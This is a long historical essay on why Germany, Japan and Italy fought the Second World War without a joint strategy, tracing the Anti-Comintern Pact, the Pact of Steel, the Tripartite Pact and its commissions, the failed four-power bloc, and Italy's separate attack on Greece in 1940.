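# Why Germany, Japan and Italy fought the Second World War without a joint strategy

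## The three powers and their agreements before 1940

Germany, Japan and Italy led the Axis, the coalition that fought Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and China in the Second World War. They became formal allies through the Tripartite Pact of September 1940 but fought largely separate wars. Italy surprised the Germans by attacking Greece that autumn. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, two months after Japan had signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet government, and in December Japan attacked the United States without first telling either ally. British officials had worried since the early 1930s that the expansionist powers would combine their plans, but the German historian Jost Dülffer finds in *German Strategy in the Tripartite Pact during the Second World War* that they did not.

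### What would count as a joint strategy

A joint strategy is an agreed set of war aims, priorities and plans that binds several allies. A coalition can have some of this and lack the rest, so four tests are more useful than one:

- Shared plans and priorities: the allies settle which enemy to beat first and who does what. The military agreement that the three powers signed in January 1942 mainly drew a line between their zones, as Dülffer points out.
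- Shared information: the allies tell one another what they know and what they are about to do. In March 1941 Hitler and his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, talked at length with the Japanese foreign minister, having decided beforehand to keep the coming invasion of the Soviet Union from him.
- Pooled resources: the allies share out weapons, fuel and shipping by common need. Early in 1943 Italian war production began to falter for lack of German supplies, according to the US Army's official history, in *The Italo-German Alliance*.
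- Common command: one body or one commander directs the forces of several allies. Germany and Italy, the same history observes, had nothing like the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the standing body of British and American service chiefs.

Before 1940 the three governments had no common war to plan, so these tests apply only loosely to their early agreements. The agreements do show that the three wanted largely different things from an alliance.

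### What each government wanted

Hitler had long aimed to conquer "living space" from the Soviet Union. On 5 November 1937 he told the heads of his armed forces and his foreign minister that the first objective was to overthrow Czechoslovakia and Austria together, and that he was convinced Britain would not fight over it. The historian Nobuo Tajima, in *Tripartite Pact between Japan, Germany and Italy*, takes this meeting as the start of German expansion in Europe. Hitler saw Britain and France chiefly as powers that might interfere, and he wanted allies in order to keep them out.

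Mussolini wanted the Mediterranean and North Africa, where Britain stood in his way. In 1937, Italian naval planners hoped that the Japanese fleet would tie down the Royal Navy in the Indian Ocean while the Italian army attacked and won in North Africa. Nicola Labanca, in *Ideology, Politics and Armaments in the Italian Strategy of the Tripartite Pact*, describes talks between Italian and Japanese officers at the end of 1938 that produced a list of questions for the two general staffs and then lapsed. The Italians put supply first, followed by codes and the exchange of information. Labanca adds that Italy's army, navy and air force were preparing for different wars, which would have made it difficult to agree on a joint plan with another country.

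Japan's first concern was China, where it had been fighting a full-scale war since July 1937. *The Military Faction Conspires to Ally Japan With Germany*, on the online library ibiblio, is part of the judgment of the tribunal that tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo after the war. It describes a cabinet decision of August 1936 to consolidate Japan's power in China, mobilise the nation for war and develop its interests in the "South Seas", meaning Southeast Asia and its raw materials, while staying on friendly terms with the Western powers. The army saw the Soviet Union as the main enemy of these plans. By September 1939 Hiroshi Oshima, the ambassador in Berlin, was telling the Germans that Japan needed tin, rubber and oil from the Dutch East Indies, cotton from India and wool from Australia.

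These territorial ambitions scarcely overlapped, but the three powers had different priorities when it came to their enemies. Japan's army wanted help against the Soviet Union, while Hitler was more immediately worried about Britain and France. Italy needed Britain weakened at sea, but the Japanese navy was in no hurry to fight the British, since a war with them might bring in the United States.

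### The Anti-Comintern Pact and its secret clause

Germany and Japan signed their first agreement in Berlin on 25 November 1936. It was nominally directed against the Comintern, the Moscow-based organisation of the world's communist parties. The public text, reproduced in ibiblio's *Some Documents Relevant to the Alliance of Germany, Japan, and Italy*, dealt more with policing than with strategy. The two governments promised to keep each other informed about the Comintern's activities, confer on defence measures and set up a standing committee.

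The military terms were in a secret attached agreement. In the English version in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Collaboration Between Japan, Germany and Italy* (1941), Article I provided that if the Soviet Union attacked or threatened to attack either state without provocation, the other would do nothing to "relieve the position" of the Soviet Union, and the two would consult at once. It did not require either state to fight. Article II, according to a summary in the same volume, barred each state from concluding a political treaty with the Soviet Union against the spirit of the pact without the other's consent.

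The Japanese Foreign Office announced on the day of signing that the agreement was not directed against the Soviet Union. French newspapers did not believe it and assumed there were secret clauses, according to cables of that week in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The pact committed each country only to not helping the other's enemy, but Japanese officials privately read more into it. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor and approved treaties, understood it as a basis for later joint military action if war with the Soviet Union threatened, according to a prosecution brief in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Japanese - German - Italian Collaboration*.

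Italy joined the Anti-Comintern Pact in November 1937. Mussolini had been moving towards Germany since he invaded Ethiopia in 1935, when Hitler stayed neutral while the League of Nations imposed sanctions; joint intervention in the Spanish Civil War brought Italy and Germany closer, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Italian protocol of accession covered the public agreement and its supplementary protocol but did not mention the secret agreement.

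By then the pact was already under strain. Japan's war in China displeased the German government, which had business there and did not want the war to draw Japanese strength away from the Soviet border. Germany shifted towards Japan early in 1938 and recognised Manchukuo, Japan's client state in Manchuria, hoping for commercial favours in return. But in July a German official in China reported that the Japanese authorities were systematically discriminating against German firms.

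### The talks of 1938–39

The Tokyo tribunal's 1948 judgment describes the next attempt at an agreement in a section that ibiblio reproduces as *The Failure of Hirota's Policy in Regard to German Economic Cooperation*. In January 1938 Ribbentrop bypassed the Japanese ambassador and suggested closer collaboration to Oshima, then only the military attaché in Berlin. The Japanese army's general staff agreed in principle, provided that the treaty was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union. When Oshima proposed a defensive alliance in July, Ribbentrop rejected a mere promise to consult if the Soviet Union attacked. He wanted an alliance against any country, so Oshima drafted one. Ministers in Tokyo believed the Germans had written the draft when they received it.

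The Japanese army and navy were willing to sign a treaty, but at the end of August they told Oshima that it should extend the Anti-Comintern Pact, that he must avoid any impression that the Western powers were the main enemy, and that Japan would not promise immediate or unconditional military aid. Oshima nevertheless told the Germans that Japan was ready for a general alliance.

In November the new foreign minister, Hachiro Arita, told his colleagues that the treaty would target Britain or France only if that country joined the Soviet Union. Ribbentrop wanted it to target Britain even on its own, and his aims extended to the United States. Tajima quotes a letter of March 1939 in which the treaty's main purpose is to keep the United States out of Europe. The Japanese army, navy and foreign ministry disagreed about much else, but all three had ruled out the United States as a target.

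In the negotiations that followed, Japan's own ambassadors pressed for Germany's terms. Arita sent a commission to Europe to make sure that Japan would not have to join a German war with the West. Oshima, by now ambassador, and Toshio Shiratori, his colleague in Rome, refused to present its proposals officially and threatened to resign unless Tokyo accepted the German draft. In April 1939 they told the Germans and Italians that Japan would join a war against Britain and France. Arita wanted them to retract this statement, and the navy minister backed him. The war minister, Seishiro Itagaki, backed the ambassadors, and the emperor reprimanded him.

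Early in May the prime minister, Kiichiro Hiranuma, wrote directly to Hitler and Mussolini. He assured them that Japan would stand by Germany and Italy even in a war that did not involve the Soviet Union, but said it could give effective military help "neither presently nor in the near future". He also asked them to be cautious in explaining the treaty's aims to others. The offer was probably of little use to Ribbentrop, who wanted the alliance to frighten the British and French governments. They were unlikely to be frightened by a treaty that Japan wanted played down.

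The tribunal was trying several of these men for conspiracy, and its account may make the army faction look more single-minded than it was. Tajima, who works from Japanese and German documents, reaches much the same conclusion on the main point. Oshima gave a similar version. In the record of his account, *Memorandum Tripartite Pact*, Japan wants an agreement aimed at Russia and Ribbentrop wants one aimed at all countries. The Japanese cabinet's divisions made the talks slow and confusing, but even a united cabinet would have had to choose whether the pact should target Germany's enemy or Japan's.

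### The Pact of Steel

Germany and Italy signed the Pact of Steel without Japan on 22 May 1939. On paper, it was by far the strongest of the early agreements. If either country became involved in hostilities, the other had to support it immediately with all its land, sea and air forces. Neither would make a separate peace, and standing commissions would oversee military and economic cooperation. The duty to help applied even if the partner had started a war of aggression, as the Munich documentation centre (nsdoku) stresses in *Mussolini-Hitler Alliance/“Steel Pact”*.

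No article of the Pact of Steel set a date before which neither partner would go to war. In April Mussolini and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had agreed to wait for a favourable moment, without settling who would decide when it had come. Mussolini had some reason to be nervous about this, because Hitler had occupied what was left of the Czech lands in March and had told him only at the last minute.

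Eight days after the signing, Mussolini wrote to Hitler that war between the rich, "plutocratic" nations and the poor and crowded ones was inevitable, and that the allies must prepare for it, according to the version of the letter that circulates online as Mussolini's *Letter to Adolf Hitler, May 30, 1939*. He wanted to delay Italy's entry until 1942, and one of his arguments, quoted by Labanca, was that Japan might finish its war in China within three years. He was thus attaching a condition to a promise he had signed as unconditional. Hitler went on planning to attack Poland that summer.

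### August 1939

Ribbentrop had warned Oshima and Shiratori in April that if Japan took too long, Germany might have to come to terms with the Soviet Union. From the end of June the Germans pursued such terms in earnest. Ribbentrop had not quite given up on Japan, and on 1 July the German ambassador in Moscow told a Soviet official that Ribbentrop was contemplating a triple alliance of Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Some Japanese diplomats had a similar idea. Tajima cites a memorandum of 19 July, from foreign ministry circles in Tokyo, that proposed a secret meeting of the Japanese, Soviet, German and Italian general staffs. This was a proposal for joint planning, but it depended on including the Soviet Union, against which the Anti-Comintern Pact had been directed.

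On 23 August, while Japanese troops were losing a battle to the Soviet army at Nomonhan, on the border between Manchuria and Mongolia, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. Article II, as reproduced in WFYI's *nazi soviet pact*, barred each signatory from supporting a third power that took up arms against the other. Germany had therefore promised not to help Japan in a war that Japan began against the Soviet Union. It is debatable who had provoked whom at Nomonhan, and so whether the secret clause about unprovoked attack applied. In either case, the clause on treaties with Moscow required Japan's consent, and Germany had signed without it. Dülffer concludes that Germany "clearly broke all commitments".

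Hitler wanted his pact with the Soviet Union to keep Britain and France out of a war over Poland. Japan was far away, and he doubted that its forces would deter them, whereas the Soviet Union was close enough to make it much harder for them to help Poland. His reasoning was fairly sound, but Britain and France declared war anyway.

In Tokyo the Hiranuma cabinet resigned, and the prime minister called the situation in Europe "complex and mysterious". The government recalled Oshima and agreed to an armistice with the Soviet Union on 15 September. Kenkichi Ueda, the Japanese commander in Manchuria, still saw Germany as useful. On 27 August he recommended hitting the Soviet army hard, using Germany and Italy to make Moscow ask for an armistice, and then forming a four-power alliance against Britain.

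Italy was the one ally with an unconditional duty to fight, but it stayed out. As the attack on Poland approached, Mussolini asked for more armaments and support than Germany could provide. Dülffer calls the demands unrealistic, which suggests that they were mainly a way to avoid fighting, though Mussolini could fairly point to his warning in May. He declared Italy "non-belligerent" and entered the war only in June 1940, when France was close to defeat.

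By the end of 1939 each government had good reason to discount the others' promises. Germany had agreed in 1936 not to make political treaties with the Soviet Union without Japan's consent, but it signed a pact with Moscow in August 1939, once Hitler saw this as a better deterrent to Britain and France than an alliance with Japan. Mussolini had learned that Hitler would choose the date of a war without consulting him. A Japanese ambassador had promised the Germans that Japan would join a war, though his cabinet never agreed to this, and Italy had stayed out of the first war to which the Pact of Steel applied.

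Ribbentrop tried again on 6 September, telling Oshima that Japan's fate depended on Germany's, offering to mediate with Moscow and encouraging Japan to expand southwards against Britain. The Japanese government responded coolly. In January 1940 Mitsumasa Yonai, who had opposed the German treaty as navy minister, became prime minister, and Arita returned to the foreign ministry. Arita later testified to the Tokyo tribunal that their policy was to keep up good relations with Germany as long as this did not seriously harm Japan's major interests.

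## The Tripartite Pact of September 1940 and its commissions

Germany's victory over France in June 1940 revived the alliance talks that had collapsed the year before. France and the Netherlands could no longer defend their colonies in Southeast Asia, and the Japanese army expected Britain to fall next. By the end of June, the French authorities in Indochina had given in to a Japanese demand to stop supplies to China. In July the British government closed the Burma Road, another of China's supply routes. Japan had a rare chance to expand southwards, and an alliance with Germany looked like a good way to secure its share of the colonies.

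The army brought down Yonai's cabinet on 16 July by refusing to name a new war minister. Prince Fumimaro Konoe formed the next cabinet, with Yosuke Matsuoka, a keen supporter of the alliance, as foreign minister. On 27 July the cabinet and the military chiefs agreed to strengthen ties with Germany and Italy, improve relations with the Soviet Union and advance into Southeast Asia, by force if conditions allowed, while trying to limit any war there to Britain. The army took this decision to mean a military alliance, while the navy took it to mean only closer political ties, according to *Political Strategy Prior to Outbreak of War, Part II* (Military History Section, Army Forces Far East, 1953), an account by former Japanese officers for the US Army. On 4 September the prime minister and the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs decided to open talks, starting with Germany, according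 to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision . . . Strengthening of the Japan-Germany-Italy Axis (Tentative Translation)*.

Japanese leaders may also have wanted to keep Germany out of the region. The Hong Kong researcher J. Yellen has argued that they feared Hitler would claim the French and Dutch colonies as spoils of war. The Russian historian Streltsov doubts this in *Japan's Joining the Tripartite Pact* (2024), because Ribbentrop had disclaimed any interest in the Dutch East Indies in May and Germany had no means of reaching them. But Germany had made no such promise about French Indochina, so a treaty recognising Japan's claims would still have been useful to Japan.

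Britain had refused Hitler's offer of peace. On 31 July he told his commanders that the British were holding out in the hope of help from the Soviet Union and the United States, and he proposed to attack the Soviet Union in the spring of 1941. He reasoned that Japan, with its northern enemy gone, would become so powerful in the Far East that the Americans would be too busy in the Pacific to help Britain. A treaty with Japan might have some of the same effect sooner.

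American policy gave the Germans a reason to hurry. In September the United States agreed to give Britain fifty destroyers for the use of bases, while the German air force was failing to defeat the British. Ribbentrop sent an envoy, Heinrich Stahmer, who reached Tokyo on 7 September. He and Matsuoka settled the outline of a treaty in three meetings. Matsuoka afterwards reported that the Germans did not think it essential for Japan to fight in Europe and wanted Japan to avoid a conflict with the United States. Both governments could therefore present the alliance as a way of keeping the Americans out of war.

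The Italian armed forces had little to do with this. On 23 September, Pietro Badoglio, the chief of the general staff, noted that Mussolini had told him of an alliance treaty due to be signed that week. Labanca found the note in the war diary of the Comando Supremo, the Italian high command.

### Why the Japanese navy agreed

The Japanese navy had opposed an alliance in 1939 and still opposed one in August 1940. Its minister, Zengo Yoshida, then had a nervous breakdown, and Koshiro Oikawa replaced him on 5 September. Oikawa accepted the pact within two weeks.

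No surviving official record explained the change, so in January 1946 Japanese demobilisation officials brought together some two dozen former naval leaders, including Oikawa, to ask how it had happened. Their answers appear in the monograph by the Military History Section, Army Forces Far East. The officers recalled that they had objected mainly to any duty to enter a war automatically. Stahmer and Matsuoka's draft promised assistance without mentioning entry into war, and Matsuoka assured the navy that each country would decide for itself. That left the officers with few arguments they were willing to use in public.

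The admirals did have one strong argument, that Japan would probably lose a long war against the United States. But the army had asked the navy to say plainly whether it could fight Britain and the United States, and had added that a navy that could not do so did not need its budget or its steel. The admirals called such a war inadvisable rather than say the navy could not fight it. The navy had been losing money and materials to the army since the war in China began, and a policy of expanding southwards promised to give it priority again.

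This testimony needs some care because the men who gave it had lost a war that many people blamed on the pact, and the monograph's foreword states that one of its purposes is to show that the navy had agreed under duress. The story about the budget is more believable because it is unflattering. The same is true of the complaint that the monograph attributes to Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the fleet, on hearing the news, that the naval leaders' thinking was "far too political".

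The Japanese naval historian Aizawa, in *Japan and the Tripartite Pact*, thinks the navy hardly changed its mind. The alliance on offer in 1938 and 1939 would have served the army's plans for a war against the Soviet Union. The 1940 version was directed against Britain and the United States, and its Japanese supporters expected the Soviet Union to join. This alliance would secure the north while Japan expanded southwards, as the navy had wanted for years. On 24 August 1939, the day after the German-Soviet pact, the head of the Navy Ministry's research section had already ranked an alliance with Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union first among Japan's options. Aizawa adds that in 1940 the navy made its consent conditional on German mediation with the Soviet Union.

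Aizawa's explanation rests partly on documents of the time, but it accounts less well for the navy's anxiety about the United States. When the navy consented, its chief of staff, Prince Fushimi, told the emperor that Japan must avoid war with the United States and that nobody could estimate the chances of victory. The two accounts fit together fairly well if the navy wanted both security against the Soviet Union and the freedom to decide whether to fight the Americans. Germany would have to provide that security through diplomacy, and the alliance would be less useful to Germany if Japan kept that freedom.

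### The six articles

Ribbentrop, the Italian foreign minister Galeazzo Ciano and the Japanese ambassador Saburo Kurusu signed the pact in Berlin on 27 September 1940. It takes up little more than a page in the official German version, which survives in English translation as *Announcement and text of the German-Italian-Japanese Three Power Pact* (Ribbentrop and Ciano, 1940).

- **Articles 1 and 2** concern spheres of leadership. Japan recognised the leadership of Germany and Italy in establishing a "new order" in Europe, and they recognised Japan's leadership in "Greater East Asia". Neither article drew a boundary.
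- **Article 3** contains the duty to assist. The three would help one another "with all political, economic, and military means" if a power not yet involved in the European war or the war in China attacked one of them.
- **Article 4** provided for joint technical commissions, whose members the three governments would appoint and which would meet "without delay".
- **Article 5** exempted relations with the Soviet Union. The pact did not affect the existing political status between each signatory and the Soviet government.
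- **Article 6** brought the pact into force at once, for ten years.

The United States and the Soviet Union were the only great powers still outside both wars. Article 5 exempted the Soviet Union, so Article 3 was a warning to the Americans, although it did not name them.

The treaty contained no plan of campaign or timetable, and it did not specify which enemy the allies should defeat first or what forces each would supply. None of its six articles obliged a signatory to consult or even inform the others before starting a war. Signatories had to assist a partner only if it was attacked, so one that struck first had no claim to their help. The treaty also did not ban a separate peace, although Germany and Italy had included such a ban in the Pact of Steel.

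Some of these gaps make sense in a treaty meant to prevent war with the United States, since the signatories would not need a plan for fighting the Americans if it worked. But on 26 September Matsuoka told a committee of the Privy Council that there was an even chance of the United States entering the European war and going to war with Japan.

The councillors asked him what help Germany could give in that case. Matsuoka said Germany had offered new weapons and would draw American attention to Europe. When they asked what the Japanese navy would do for Germany and Italy, he said the joint military commission would have to study this. The chairman of the planning board told the same committee that 1.9 billion yen of Japan's 2.1 billion yen in annual imports came from Britain and the United States. Nearly all its aviation fuel came from the United States. The council approved the treaty unanimously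 at midnight. The former officers who described the meeting for the Military History Section, Army Forces Far East, concluded that Japanese diplomacy was "a complete bluff", which seems fair on their evidence.

### Who would decide that an ally had been attacked

Much depended on what counted as being "attacked". The Americans were already arming Britain and could do Germany serious harm without declaring war. According to Streltsov, the German draft therefore covered both open and concealed attacks. The German negotiators hoped that a definite threat of war with all three powers would deter the Americans.

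The Japanese did not want to be drawn into war by an incident in the Atlantic. They offered mutual assistance by all possible means, with no explicit duty to fight, and the Germans accepted this for the public text. Matsuoka then obtained further concessions in a secret exchange of letters with Eugen Ott, the German ambassador in Tokyo. The three governments would consult on whether an attack had taken place, and Japan would be free to choose whether to go to war. Japan would also keep the former German islands in the Pacific that it already held.

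Streltsov relies here on an older study, and he wrongly lists Hitler among the men who signed the pact. But Dülffer agrees that the letters were important. He writes that they contained concessions without which there would have been no pact, and that they went against Ribbentrop's orders. Ott presumably thought a weak treaty was better than none.

If an American warship escorting supplies to Britain had fired on a German submarine, the German draft would have given Hitler a strong claim to Japanese help. Under the letters, the Japanese government could have asked for a discussion, concluded that Germany had provoked the incident and stayed neutral. Even if it agreed that the Americans had attacked, it could have chosen some form of assistance short of war. In 1938 Ribbentrop had rejected an alliance that merely required the parties to consult, but his ambassador had now agreed to something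 close to one, at least where Japan was concerned.

Japan's leaders had good reasons not to promise that they would fight whenever Germany and the United States went to war. Germany had broken its word to them in 1939, they still had a war to finish in China, and such a promise would have let Hitler decide when Japan entered its largest war. Without that promise, Germany could not rely on Japan in the one situation for which it had wanted the treaty.

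### The attempt to bring in the Soviet Union

The Japanese government expected the pact to improve its relations with Moscow. In documents attached to the pact, Germany promised to promote a friendly understanding between Japan and the Soviet Union and to offer to mediate. On 3 October the Japanese Foreign Ministry drew up guidelines for dividing Asia into spheres of influence with the Soviet Union, which would then join a four-power alliance. Ribbentrop had much the same idea. On 13 October he wrote to Stalin to propose that the four powers settle their interests on a world scale, and he invited the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Berlin.

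Stalin was interested enough to prepare carefully. According to Tajima, he instructed Molotov on 9 November to find out exactly what the Germans were offering, including who was to have Mongolia, Xinjiang, Tibet and India. Stalin was also willing to join Germany in mediating between Japan and China.

Molotov met Hitler and Ribbentrop on 12 and 13 November. On the last evening Ribbentrop presented a draft agreement whose secret protocols proposed that all four powers expand southwards. Germany would take central Africa and Italy the north and north-east of the continent. Japan would expand south of its home islands and Manchukuo, and the Soviet Union towards the Indian Ocean. Much of this territory belonged to the British Empire, which the Germans discussed as though it were already bankrupt. Molotov wanted to talk about Finland, Bulgaria and the Turkish Straits, places close to the Soviet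 Union where German and Soviet ambitions already conflicted and a promise about India was of little use.

The Soviet government sent its answer on 26 November. It was prepared to accept a four-power agreement on four conditions:

- Germany had to withdraw its troops from Finland.
- The Soviet Union was to have security arrangements in Bulgaria and the Straits.
- The other powers had to accept its claims in the region stretching from Batumi and Baku to the Persian Gulf.
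- Japan had to give up its coal and oil concessions in northern Sakhalin.

Japan took no part in these talks, and the Sakhalin condition would have been painful for it. Oikawa had told the Privy Council two months earlier that the two places where Japan might obtain oil peacefully in a long war were northern Sakhalin and the Dutch East Indies.

Hitler made no counter-offer. On 18 December he ordered the armed forces to prepare for Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union. Historians differ about how real the alternative had been. Kagatani's *The Strategy of the Axis Powers in the Pacific War* summarises the historian Masaki Miyake's view that Germany had two foreign policies at once. Ribbentrop wanted a continental bloc against Britain, Hitler was hostile to the Soviet Union, and Matsuoka failed to see the difference. Tajima argues that Hitler's decision of 31 July was still open to revision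 in the autumn. Dülffer regards the bloc as the weaker of the two options, which Hitler supported only temporarily. Dülffer's reading seems more likely, given how quickly Hitler dropped the idea. The Soviet demands were large, but they were an opening position, and Hitler did not try to reduce them.

The Germans did make some effort to help Japan reach a settlement with China. On 11 November Ribbentrop summoned the Chinese ambassador and asked whether Chiang Kai-shek, the head of the Chinese government, would compromise with Japan. He hinted that Germany might otherwise recognise the rival government under Wang Jingwei, which the Japanese had set up in Nanjing. Chiang had no intention of making peace, but he saw that an offer of German mediation might make the British, Americans and Soviets do more for him. On 28 November the Japanese gave up seeking a settlement with Chiang, and two days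 later they recognised Wang's government.

The Japanese navy had consented to the pact on the condition that Germany mediate with Moscow, and the Germans let Japan go on hoping that the Soviet Union would join. According to Streltsov, the Japanese government did not learn how Molotov's talks had ended until Matsuoka visited Berlin in late March 1941. Ribbentrop then told him that Soviet membership was out of the question. By that time Germany had been preparing for war with the Soviet Union for months.

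### The commissions

Matsuoka had told the Privy Council that the joint military commission would work out how the allies should help one another. The three governments set up political, military and economic commissions in Berlin. The treaty had promised meetings without delay, but the governments approved the rules of the military commissions only in May and June 1941, some eight months after signing it and shortly before Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

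The rules, which Labanca describes from the Italian war diary, were not designed for running a war. A member had to give five days' notice of any topic, although a great deal can happen in a campaign in that time. Each decision required the agreement of all three countries' representatives, and if they disagreed, they set the question aside without a vote. A veto is not unusual among sovereign allies and need not prevent a compromise, but these commissions had no authority of their own to press for one.

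The military side became somewhat active after Japan entered the war. The pact's general council met at the end of February 1942, and a military commission met at the beginning of June. Meetings were supposed to be monthly. Labanca sees little sign that they achieved much and thinks they mainly exposed the allies' suspicions of one another.

The Italian armed services were slow to find staff for the work. In late February 1942 the Comando Supremo was still urging them to set up their Tripartite offices. The air force opened one at the beginning of April, a year and a half after the signing. It had its own reason to do so, since it was planning a flight between Rome and Tokyo. The Comando Supremo's diary had a regular section on military relations with Germany but never had one on relations with Japan.

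The diary does not mention the commissions' proceedings, which may be because they were secret. German or Japanese files might therefore show more activity than the Italian ones. However, Dülffer, who approaches the subject from the German side, also finds that the commissions never became important. The Italian command did most of its business with the Germans directly. Its requests to Japan were usually for rubber or other raw materials, and it could make them to the Japanese officers in Rome.

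### The American response

The pact could still have been useful without working commissions, if it had made the American government more cautious. Konoe told the Privy Council that a humble attitude would only make the United States more domineering, and that Japan had to show strength. Matsuoka argued that the alliance was the best way to prevent war with the United States.

In public, the American government was unimpressed. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, said that the treaty only confirmed an existing situation and that American policy had taken it into account. American newspapers saw that the treaty was meant to divide their country's attention between two oceans and reduce its help to Britain. Some took the treaty as a sign that the German campaign against Britain was going badly.

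According to Dülffer, most Americans regarded the pact as a provocation and an attempt to encircle them, and their government sped up its aid to Britain and its own preparations for war. Streltsov also points to the trade restrictions on Japan, which by early 1941 covered scrap metal, aviation fuel, steel, zinc and nickel. It is hard to say how many of these were due to the pact. The US embargo on scrap iron came at the end of September 1940, just after Japanese troops had entered northern Indochina. The chronology by the Military History Section, Army Forces Far East, gives it the same date as the signing, so it can hardly have been a considered reaction to the treaty. The occupation of Indochina would probably have led to some sanctions even without the pact.

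Before the pact, Americans could treat Japanese expansion as a regional problem. Afterwards, hardliners in Washington could present each Japanese move southwards as part of a German plan to conquer the world, which made it harder for Japan to negotiate. Chiang wrote at the end of September 1940 that the alliance would only strengthen American efforts to contain Japan, and he called it a turning point towards China's victory.

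The United States stayed out of the war for fourteen months after the pact, until Japan attacked it. This is weak evidence that the pact worked, because the country already had a strong isolationist tradition. Germany also wanted to cut Britain off from American help, and that help increased. The Russian historian Vassili Molodiakov has suggested that a bloc including the Soviet Union would probably have deterred the Americans, because they would have thought they could not win a war against all four powers. This is speculation, although Japanese and German diplomats were thinking along similar lines in October 1940.

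The Ott–Matsuoka letters probably do not explain why the deterrent failed, because they were secret and the published treaty looked much firmer than the actual arrangement. Japan therefore drew the hostility that a close ally of Germany could expect, even though it had kept the right not to act as one.

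## Italy's separate war in Greece and North Africa, 1940–1943

Italy attacked Greece on 28 October 1940, a month after signing the Tripartite Pact. Mussolini had told Hitler in general terms that he meant to act against Greece, but not when, and the pact did not oblige him to say more. He had entered the war in June intending to fight a "parallel war", beside Germany but for Italian aims and under Italian command. By spring 1941, Germany had sent aircraft to Sicily, tanks to Libya and an army into Greece.

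### What Mussolini wanted

In June 1940 Mussolini thought that France had already lost, and that Italy had to enter the war before the French surrendered to get the French territory he claimed. The German naval officer Andreas Krug gives this as the reason for the timing in *Coordination and Command Relationships Between Axis Powers in the Naval War*, a 2005 staff-college study. But the Italian army advanced little in the Alps, and the armistice with France let Italy occupy only a narrow strip along the border. If Britain also made peace that summer, Mussolini would have gained very little from the war.

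In *Mussolini Unleashed* (1982), the American historian MacGregor Knox argues that Mussolini had a programme of conquest and wanted more than a share of the spoils. The programme was meant to free Italy from confinement in the Mediterranean, where Britain controlled the exits at Gibraltar and Suez. Victory would also strengthen him at home against the king, the generals and the Church, who still limited his power. On this reading, he had a strong reason to keep the Germans out of his campaigns, since a victory won by German generals would have strengthened him much less at home.

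Mussolini's commanders were far less keen on entering the war than he was. In April 1940 the chief of the Italian navy, Domenico Cavagnari, warned that Italy could not replace the ships it would lose, and might arrive at the peace talks with no territorial gains, no fleet and perhaps no air force. When war broke out in 1939, the armed forces had only enough ammunition, fuel and clothing for a few months. According to Labanca, Mussolini told Badoglio, the chief of the general staff, at the end of March 1940 that they must "leave much to the unexpected". His policy made some sense if the war was nearly over, but Italy could not fight a long war alone.

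The Germans had done at least as much as the Italians to keep the two wars apart. Italy twice asked for talks between the general staffs, in May 1938 and February 1939. In a memorandum of November 1938, Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the German armed forces high command, proposed that each country have its own theatre, with no common command. When talks took place in the spring of 1939, he ordered the German chiefs to avoid discussing strategy and operations. That June the two navies divided the seas, with Italy taking the Mediterranean and Germany the Atlantic. On 5 June 1940, five days before Italy entered the war, Hitler called for closer contacts between the armed forces but insisted that each country run its operations completely independently.

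In mid-July 1940 the Italian navy proposed discussing the war against Britain with the German naval staff, which claimed to be too busy planning the invasion of England. Krug finds that the staff actually feared another long list of requests for equipment and did not expect the Italians to contribute anything useful. Mussolini's parallel war was therefore fairly convenient for the Germans, as long as it tied down British ships and required nothing from them.

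The two navies did cooperate in the Atlantic. Cavagnari offered to send 25 to 40 submarines there under German command, and in September 1940 the Italian navy opened a submarine base at Bordeaux. Over the next three years, 32 Italian submarines sank 109 ships, about 594,000 tons. This equalled 5.9 per cent of what the German U-boats sank in the Atlantic, according to *Research Newsletter Issue #4 Jul* (2024), which summarises an article from the journal *War in History*. Mussolini could accept German command more easily in the Atlantic because Italy had no territorial claims there.

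### The decision to attack Greece

Hitler wanted the Balkans quiet in 1940 because Germany depended on the region for food and especially Romanian oil, so he had tried to restrain Italian ambitions there. In August he and Mussolini imposed a settlement that gave part of Romania to Hungary, and they guaranteed Romania's remaining territory. Romania's new ruler, Ion Antonescu, then asked for German help, and the first members of a German military mission arrived on 7 October. The mission was to protect the oil fields, train the Romanian army and prepare for a possible attack on the Soviet Union.

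Germany did not officially notify Italy, which had joined it in guaranteeing Romania, that German troops were entering the country. According to *The Military-Political Situation in the Balkans*, part of a 1953 US Army study, Mussolini was indignant and decided to retaliate by taking Greece without notifying Hitler. Ciano's diary records him saying on 12 October that Hitler would learn of it from the newspapers. Mussolini also believed he was entitled to act because Hitler had twice agreed that the Mediterranean and the Adriatic were Italian spheres of interest.

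The quarrel over Romania was probably more of a trigger than a cause of the attack on Greece. Mussolini had already considered attacking Greece or Yugoslavia during the summer, but the Germans had discouraged him. He expected the occupation of Greece to be little more than a police action, and it appealed to him partly because he thought Italy could manage it without German help.

On 15 October Mussolini met a small group of ministers and generals and decided to attack Greece before the end of the month. The heads of the navy and air force did not attend. Badoglio opposed the invasion, but Mussolini overruled him and later made him the scapegoat for its failure. The government had begun to demobilise a large part of the army in Italy only about two weeks before the meeting.

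The Germans had some warning of the attack on Greece. Their attachés in Rome noticed signs of Italian preparations during October, and in a letter dated 19 October Mussolini told Hitler that he intended to act soon, without naming a day. Hitler was travelling to meet the Spanish and French leaders, and the letter reached him only about five days later. He sent no veto but arranged to see Mussolini in Florence. When he arrived on the morning of 28 October, the attack had already begun. The date surprised him more than the intention did, but Mussolini had plainly timed his letter to make it difficult for Hitler to stop him.

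Italy had roughly 140,000 men in Albania, which it had occupied in 1939, and attacked Greece from there through high mountains at the start of winter. The Italians had some early success, but the Greeks drove them back to their starting line. On 14 November the Greeks opened an offensive and pushed deep into Albania, threatening Valona, the main Italian supply port. Mussolini blamed bad weather, the desertion of nearly all the Albanians in his units, and Bulgaria, whose passivity had let the Greeks move eight divisions from their eastern border. There had been no joint staff discussion beforehand, where any of these problems might have come up.

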